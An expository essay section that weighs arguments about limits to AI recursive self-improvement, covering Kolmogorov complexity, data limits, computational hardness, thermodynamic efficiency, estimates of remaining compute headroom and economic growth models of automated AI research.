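Mahoney defined recursive self-improvement very narrowly. He told Denis (2008), a fellow member of the SL4 mailing list, that it must use only information available at the start. His definition therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, which are among the best examples of systems becoming more capable.

Even for a sealed program, the bound limits intelligence only if a more intelligent program must have a higher complexity, which is false. Adding random bits to a program raises its complexity without making it more intelligent. A reply to *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post on a version of the argument from Twitter, compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One draws straight lines between a hundred recorded points. The other uses the equation for a parabola, with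 the ball's starting position and speed and the Moon's gravity. The second program is simpler and predicts better.

Legg's theorem doesn't support the argument. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must be complex, but making a predictor more complex needn't help it learn more sequences. Yudkowsky made the same point about mathematical ability in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. By Kolmogorov's measure, everything this civilisation learns amounts to 400 bits. A human programmer's brain would have far higher complexity, even though the programmer is not more powerful than the civilisation.

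John von Neumann believed that automata above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves. This is consistent with the bound because, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, he took complexity to mean the ability to do very difficult and involved things. That ability can grow while the length of the shortest description stays almost the same.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. Yampolskiy offered a proof by contradiction that self-improvement is impossible. He argued that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, it could already solve the problem, because the rewriting is part of the solution. But a program that needs a billion years of rewriting to solve a problem is much less useful than the rewritten version that solves it in a minute.

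DeepMind's game program AlphaZero became better than any human player without learning from human games. It started with only the rules and a training method, both simple to describe. Finzi and colleagues note that standard information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They propose a different measure, called epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and computation alone can increase this measure.

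Zenil and colleagues give a simple case. One of 1,024 boxes contains a prize, and the contents of the full set of boxes, which never change, determine where it is. Identifying the right box takes ten bits of information. A searcher who has opened no boxes has zero bits, and one who has opened half of them has gained 5.5 bits on average.

A sealed program still needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. A model trained only to imitate its own output can at best produce an exact copy of itself, and its successors may get worse because each generation learns from a limited sample. In the simplest mathematical model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation learns from N items and loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, so with 1,000 items half of it disappears in about 700 generations. AlphaZero avoided this because the rules of the game determined who had won.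 A proof checker can also reject a bad proof, and a clock can show whether a program runs faster. These checks can be part of the sealed program, so self-improvement in mathematics or coding could achieve a lot without new facts from outside.

### Learning from the world takes time

A program cut off from new data can't discover everything, however fast it is. If all its data fit both the theory that a new drug is safe and the theory that the drug damages the liver, further thought won't settle which is true, so someone has to test the drug. The formal version of this limit is the data-processing inequality, by which a program's output can't contain more information about something in the outside world than its inputs did.

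The need for outside data therefore limits how quickly AI can improve as well as how far. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It can think longer about each observation, but the observations don't arrive any faster. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a month-long experiment would take the equivalent of 83 years. If experiments that nobody can speed up take up a tenth of a research project's time, even instantaneous thinking makes the project only ten times faster.

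Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments by choosing them well and extracting more from each. Cell cultures and drug trials take weeks or years, but most experiments on AI consist of training and testing models, which more chips can speed up. The data-processing inequality thus gives little reason to expect slow progress in AI software, even if laboratory work slows progress in medicine. Yampolskiy suggested in 2015 that controlling an AI's access to outside information might control how fast it improves. This would probably work better on an AI that studies biology than on one that studies its own code.

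### Hard problems and typical ones

Another argument for a low ceiling comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are already about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

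More computing power helps little with problems of this kind in the worst case. If a method takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, a computer ten trillion times faster can only solve problems with n larger by 43 in the same time.

Even approximate answers to some problems are also hard to compute. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, where each linked pair has a rule by which the colour of one point determines the colour of the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks in which hardly any can.

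Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for a large group of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard approximation method. One example is dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Semidefinite programming always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number, and guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

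This limit applies to people as much as to machines, and an AI proved it before people did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The proof also illustrates how little Kolmogorov complexity has to do with difficulty. A short program that checked all possible proofs in order would eventually have printed one, but experts had searched for 24 years without success.

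Some supposed limits rest on conjectures, which can turn out to be false. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that in October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published it with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had based many claims about hard problems on it. A disproof gives no practical shortcut for such problems, but the case is a reason to be cautious about limits that depend on conjectures.

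A proof that a problem is hard seldom matters much in practice, because it concerns the worst cases, and typical cases are often far easier. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen points out that people have exactly solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities, and have found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. Companies can also change the problem, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people do. People don't have perfect solutions either, so an AI only needs better shortcuts than theirs to outcompete them.

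Cryptography is an exception, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. A very intelligent AI might be unable to break a good cipher by calculation. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that intelligence agencies usually get around ciphers by stealing keys, tampering with equipment or exploiting bugs, and an AI could do the same.

The same essay discusses an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam that designing minds is too hard for an intelligence explosion to happen. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as they are, because it can do only twice the work. That mind would be less intelligent than the AI itself. The calculation assumes that the AI has the same time and computing power as its designers had and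 starts from nothing. An AI that improves an existing design, or runs on more chips, doesn't face this limit.

### How near the limits are, and what it is that explodes

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He suggested that intelligence may have natural limits, just as the number of stable relationships in a human group seems to be limited to between 100 and 250. He saw no reason to think that people are close to those limits, but little reason to assume that the limits are far above human intelligence. He also said that no amount of progress will let a machine solve problems that have no general method of solution.

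Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to Walsh that he had made almost the same arguments two years earlier and now found them weaker than they looked. He argued that the limits may be too far away to notice during an intelligence explosion, and that a machine can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems. Walsh had argued that improvements might shrink so quickly that their total stays bounded. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

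Yampolskiy is right that the harmonic series grows without limit, but its sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. An AI that improved this way would have no ceiling, but after a while it would hardly seem to improve, so the speed of the gains matters more here than whether they have a limit.

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. In 2016 he could point out that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves. That evidence is out of date because AI systems now help write the code for their successors, though how far such improvement can go remains uncertain. Chess programs and the Unique Games proof show that, in at least some fields, the limit is above the best human performance. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy could say how far above, and no theorem about complexity or computability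 establishes the distance.

In 2012, Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing power grows enormously, from an explosion in intelligence itself. If a computer simulating a society of minds speeds up the minds and their world equally, the minds notice nothing, while people outside see events speed up until they can no longer follow them. If the extra power goes into creating more minds, each is as intelligent as before, though the society may invent things faster. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible even with better algorithms, but he gave little argument for this. People who expect a software intelligence explosion now worry about that scenario.

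A speed explosion alone could have major consequences for people outside the computer. A machine that reasons no better than a good scientist, but runs at a thousand times human speed, would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Even if Walsh's limit existed and lay close to the human level, people might have only weeks to respond.

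## Estimates of how much room for improvement is left

No theorem gives the distance between present AI and its limits, so people have had to estimate it. The fullest attempt is Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, better chips by about 6, and producing more chips by about 5, with another 9 if the chips could use the Sun's entire energy output. They call it a rough research note and have limited confidence in it, which is reasonable because several of its steps are little more than guesses.

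### Thirteen orders of magnitude from software

The software estimate compares AI with the human brain. Davidson and colleagues put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations. They projected that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 operations, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 turned out about as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as many operations to learn. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore improve training efficiency by five orders of magnitude.

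Software could probably also learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. The brain evolved through blind search and had to be made of living tissue, and people have to pool their knowledge through speech. Davidson and colleagues think that removing these handicaps would add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. This brings the total to between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. The total covers only training efficiency, so other software gains would raise it somewhat.

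The estimate for chips is measured in operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Assuming ten erasures per operation, the best possible chip would do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for chips in early 2025. The gap is six and a half orders of magnitude, rounded down to six in the estimate. Chips of the present kind could achieve only about two of those six, based on the research group Epoch AI's estimate that they could improve about 200-fold.

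The estimate for chip production depends on how much energy AI could use. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues suppose this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would add a further factor of a billion.

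Each kind of improvement multiplies effective compute, so the orders of magnitude add up:

| What improves | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 13 |
| Software and chip technology | about 19 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | about 24 |
| All of these, with all the Sun's energy | about 33 |

### Where the arithmetic is weakest

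The 10^29 operations estimate is an extrapolation, and human-level AI may need far fewer. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell predicted that human-level AI would take about as much training as GPT-4, which used thousands of times fewer operations than 10^29. If a roughly human-level model needed only 10^26, the gap between AI and the brain would be two orders of magnitude rather than five, and the software total would fall to between 6 and 14 orders of magnitude. The brain's 10^24 is also uncertain, and Cannell gives a range of 10^23 to 10^25 for thirty years of learning.

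A bigger problem is the estimate that software might surpass the brain by 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues take this range from a then-unpublished calculation by Davidson. They give sensible reasons why the brain isn't optimal, but don't show how those reasons add up to a factor of at least ten thousand and perhaps a trillion. This step accounts for the whole spread between 9 and 17, and 13 is the midpoint.

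The figure of ten erasures per operation is optimistic for ordinary chips. A multiplication takes in two eight-bit numbers and outputs one, so the chip must lose at least eight bits. But an ordinary multiplier has hundreds of small gates, and most of them lose information too. A chip could get down to ten erasures only if nearly all the intermediate steps were reversible, although Davidson and colleagues meant the figure as a limit for non-reversible computing. With 300 erasures per operation, the room for improvement in chips shrinks from six and a half orders of magnitude to five. Fully reversible computing could increase that room again, since Landauer's limit wouldn't apply.

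The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and 3,000 times as much would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels would have to cover much of the ocean as well as the land. A programme a tenth as large would lower the estimate by one order of magnitude. The hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity is a judgement about what people would accept, even though the estimate is meant to exclude human constraints.

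Together, these changes reduce the total for software, chip technology and chip production on Earth from 24 orders of magnitude to about 19. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 and still leave enormous room for improvement.

### Ceilings that have no number

Ord's list of ceilings, published in August 2026, includes several that the estimate leaves out:

| Ceiling | What stops progress there | Estimate by Davidson and colleagues |
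|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Chaotic systems and clever opponents can be unpredictable even to a perfect reasoner | None |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star, and reaching others is slow | About 33 orders of magnitude in all |
| Type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | About 2 orders from chip technology |
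| Type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm | None |
| Training data | The data lack what people can't put into words or know only from context | None |
| The starting AI | Its own limitations halt the climb early | None |

Expanding to other stars would raise the limit on resources only slowly. If a civilisation spread at a steady speed in every direction, its resources would grow at most with the cube of time. Ord therefore expects any superintelligence with a galaxy's resources to be a long way off, even if it would be more intelligent than one with the resources of a single star.

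Most of the limits that AI may reach first have no numerical estimate. The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude is for software in general, and neural networks might never achieve that much improvement. Ord adds that a system's growing size or complexity could stop it from improving long before it was optimal. Two explosions that began with different systems might therefore stop at different levels, and a new type of algorithm could then restart progress.

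### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that brains waste a lot of energy. To send a signal, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres. He estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, and took this as evidence that AI could be far more efficient than people.

Cannell, who works on machine learning, thinks the brain is close to the practical limit of efficiency. His essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that if so, takeoff will be slower, because engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match the brain. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips could go on improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched it, and an intelligence explosion could compress those decades into a much shorter time.

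His calculation has three parts. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, but Cannell argues that a conventional switch working near this minimum would be too unreliable to use, and that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt. A conventional wire also loses up to 1 electronvolt for every nanometre a bit travels, which comes to about a watt for all the brain's wiring. Finally, a synapse, the junction between two neurons, performs something like a multiplication by letting charged particles through. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels (eight-bit precision) takes around 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and gets between 0.1 and 1 watt for all the synapses. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it is within roughly a factor of ten of his minimum.

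*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from April 2023, disputes all three parts. A machine can recover much of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit, so even a very reliable machine needn't lose 1 electronvolt. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to work by counting particles. Digital multiplication needs a minimum of 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

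Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the message requires. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects that a neuron also uses far more energy than it needs to send a single bit along its fibre, though he considers some cellular processes, such as making proteins, very efficient.

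Much of this dispute is about which ceiling to use. Cannell thought that graphics chips in 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, which is close to the 200-fold improvement that Davidson and colleagues use for chips of the present kind. His critics' figure of 0.32 electronvolts counts only the loss of the two input numbers, which is similar to the ten erasures used in the estimate of six orders of magnitude. Cannell's estimate and his critics' figure can both be right, but it is still unclear how soon engineers, or AI systems doing engineering, could move beyond conventional designs.

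An entry in a 2023 contest to check Cannell's work, discussed in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, distinguishes the computing power needed to imitate a brain's mechanisms from the "amount of computation" the brain performs. Estimates of the first don't establish the second, so dividing them by the brain's energy use gives a doubtful measure of efficiency. The same caution applies to the figure of 10^24 operations for a lifetime of learning.

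Even if Cannell is right about the brain, AI could use more energy than a brain does. A reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggests a brain the size of a factory. One gigawatt, the output of a large power plant, would run 100 million brains at 10 watts each. Cannell himself thinks the world could support billions of human-level AI agents without using dramatically more power. His better argument is that chip makers can't increase their output by several orders of magnitude overnight.

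### Does Landauer's limit prevent a fast takeoff?

Some people argue that Landauer's limit rules out a fast takeoff. On this view, AI can become much more capable only by computing more, each joule allows only a limited number of operations, and power plants take years to build. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* adds that intelligence probably rises more slowly than computing power. For example, an AI that scored 200 on some scale of intelligence and used a kilowatt might need ten times the power to gain a few more points. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that today's chips use too much energy for superintelligence to emerge at all. They reason that such a system would have to outperform a large population of people while running on hardware far less efficient than human brains.

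Diminishing returns will probably end progress at some point, but that point need not be near human ability. One reply to the singularity essay says that ten doublings beyond human intelligence within a week would be enough to count as a singularity. Energy costs also leave a lot of room for improvement. A machine 10,000 times less efficient than a 20-watt brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about ten dollars an hour, which is less than many people's time costs.

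Another reply starts from the existence of very intelligent people. By the age of twenty, a person's brain has used about three megawatt-hours, so no law of physics prevents a mind of that quality from learning on so little energy. The essay's author objected that people don't start from nothing, because evolution spent millions of years producing the roughly 700 megabytes of information in human DNA. The answer was that writing 700 megabytes into a memory needs only a few trillionths of a joule at Landauer's limit. That settles what physics allows, but someone would still have to find the right 700 megabytes, which could take a long time. The estimate of 10^24 operations for the brain also leaves out this search, so matching the brain's efficiency may be harder than it looks.

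The argument from Landauer's limit also leaves out software. A better algorithm raises effective compute on the same chips and electricity, so the limit on energy per erasure can't prevent a software intelligence explosion. Cannell thinks the brain's software is efficient too, but he calls that argument softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware.

The energy argument is stronger against a takeoff that needs new chips and power plants. But the delay then comes mainly from construction, and people can build more chips without getting any closer to Landauer's limit.

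### Seventeen years or twenty months

How long 13 orders of magnitude of software progress would take depends on the pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which they combined into a single scale of capability. They then described each model's capability C by the equation

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra operations help, and b measures the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That has the same effect as multiplying the training operations by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth as many operations each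 year to reach the same capability.

A sixfold gain per year is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so 13 orders of magnitude would take about 17 years. At ten times that pace, they would take 20 months. Ten times the pace means ten years of progress in one, which is far more than a sixtyfold gain per year. At sixtyfold per year, they would still take just over seven years.

| Software ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Time at sixfold a year | Time at ten times that pace |
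|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.6 years | 14 months |
| 13 | 16.7 years | 20 months |
| 17 | 21.8 years | 26 months |

Moving the ceiling from the bottom of the range to the top roughly doubles the time, while changing the pace makes a tenfold difference.

The tenfold speed-up is only an assumption, but even today's pace is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got yearly gains of 4, 5 or 20 times, depending on which Llama family they used, and their full range runs from no gain to 50 times. Their central estimate was ninefold for only the models with the most efficient software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Progress of 13 orders of magnitude would take 43 years at the low end of that range and less than 8 at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*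 (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a capability other models have already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Uncertainty about the present pace therefore changes the estimated time to reach the ceiling more than moving the ceiling from 9 to 17 orders of magnitude does.

The time progress can continue is the number of orders of magnitude left divided by the number gained each year, so a tenfold change in either matters equally. The pace matters more in the example because the top of the ceiling range is less than twice the bottom, but that range depends on ruling out much lower ceilings. If progress stalled after one order of magnitude, perhaps for lack of data, it would have lasted only about 15 months at sixfold a year. The lower ceilings on Ord's list make such an early stall possible, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is.

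The calculation also assumes that the pace stays constant until the ceiling, which is unlikely. AP (2026), reporting on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says Anthropic is already developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. If the pace began at sixfold a year and doubled every year, 13 orders of magnitude would take about four years, and raising the ceiling from 9 to 17 orders of magnitude would add only ten months. If the pace halved every year instead, the total gain would never exceed a factor of 36, which is below even the lowest of these ceilings.

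Progress might also slow if companies stopped adding chips. Ho and colleagues assume that a software improvement helps small and large training runs equally, but they didn't have enough data to check. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the measured software progress may therefore come from training ever larger models. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips might not get a sixfold gain each year, and it could need much longer than 17 years to gain 13 orders of magnitude.

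## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement adds to the research effort, but the easiest improvements run out. In growth models, the relative strength of these two effects determines whether progress speeds up, holds steady or fades. Most of these models come from economics, where the same equations describe how new ideas raise output.

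### The basic growth equation

Let A be some measure of AI's ability. In the simplest model, the speed at which A grows depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much a more able AI speeds up its own improvement. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, regardless of the AI's ability. If r is 1, an AI with twice the ability improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows more slowly than exponentially. For example, if r is 1/2, A eventually rises with the square of time.

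When r is above 1, doublings get faster, each taking 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.5, that factor is 0.71, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to 3.4 years, when A becomes infinite in the equation, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. People who use the equation think it could fit for a while, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, before some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. The equation has roughly fitted human population growth. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. More people had more ideas, and the better technology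 that resulted could feed more people. The acceleration ended in the 1960s, as birth rates fell.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent r combines several effects. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones separated two of them in a model of technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth a given group of researchers can achieve by 16%.

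If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady advance of technology to growth in the number of people working on it.

AI could increase the number of researchers much faster, because a laboratory can run more copies of a program whenever the program becomes more efficient. Suppose that A is the amount of research labour that AI supplies per unit of computing power, and that a laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power, C. Its AI workforce is then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

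dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the basic equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away when λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last.

Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above one and slows if it is below one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's intelligence explosion therefore need not follow even when AI does all the research.

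### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has become more efficient with how fast research effort has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in 2025 and argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their range as 1 to 4, alongside estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for computer vision and language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives another estimate for the period after AI has fully automated AI research.

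| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| AI software after full automation (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Every range includes values above one, and all but one also include values below it.

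Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for the training efficiency of computer vision programs. They doubled it to 2.8 because a laboratory can use more efficient training to make a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. They raised it to 4 for improvements that come after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Then they lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because past researchers could pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware made possible. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because they think returns fall as software gets closer to its limits. Each adjustment has a sensible reason, but each is also larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate is only weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

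### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden used these returns to simulate an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. It starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but progress doesn't become 900 times faster, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the model, the total research input is

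R = L^α C^(1−α),

where C is now the computing power available for experiments and α is about one half. Because labour counts for only part of the input, growth runs away only if λα is greater than β, and the returns to research become λα/β.

By this formula, the 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress about 15 times faster. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times faster for AI progress as a whole. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times faster for software progress, with a median of 8. They leaned towards lower figures partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

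At their median values, λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the last. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting a gain in ability as equivalent to having more copies. The eightfold jump in labour shortens the doubling time to 11 days. If returns then stayed at 1.2, the pace would take about five and a half months to double again, by which time software would have improved a millionfold. In the median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in labour, and much less comes from better software speeding up further improvement. Even so, the level of software in the equation would reach infinity after 11 months.

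The model prevents this by making returns fall steadily to zero at a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Returns that start at 1.2 drop below one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

After running the model with many combinations of values, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from both software and extra chips. Since they attribute half of that pace to software, three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They also report that Ege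 Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress.

### Chips for experiments

The strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would have to wait for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited computing power for experiments and limited data among the things that could slow such an explosion. How much limited computing power would matter depends on how well extra thinking can make up for it.

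In Davidson and Houlden's formula, it can always do so to some extent. If α is one half and the supply of chips is fixed, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research input, and a million times the labour gives 1,000 times. Another standard formula is

R = 2/(1/L + 1/C).

If L and C both start at 1 and C stays there, 900 times the labour gives slightly less than twice the research input under the second formula, and no amount of labour can give more than twice. The first formula allows an explosion and the second rules it out, though they give almost the same answer for small changes. A 10% increase in labour, for example, raises research input by 4.9% under the first and 4.8% under the second. It is hard to tell which formula is right using data from laboratories where labour and chips have grown together.

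Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace chips from how laboratories responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. Experiments clearly use a lot of chips, but that doesn't show how many of them were necessary. AI researchers interviewed by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario thought that losing 90% of their computing power would slow them by only 40%. Better researchers could also run smaller experiments and waste fewer on bugs.

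### Tasks that AI cannot do

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

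An intelligence explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit research output. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only tenfold if extra work on one task could not make up for too little work on another. At the moderate degree of substitution that Tadepalli considers most likely, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

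Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the threshold of one, though efficiency only barely. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, at 45%, is how quickly efficiency is improving. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so the true conditions may be stricter. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on its share of the tasks, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

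Uneven progress can produce a brief acceleration. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other stage hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. They add that some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become only twice as fast.

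AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Software research would then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

According to one analysis, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The analysis roughly estimates the actual effect since the launch of coding agents at 9%. Because the effect has been growing, the analysis does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

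### Feedback through chips and money

Software that falls short of the threshold by itself could still be part of a larger feedback loop that exceeds it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every field. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if tasks are automated quickly enough.

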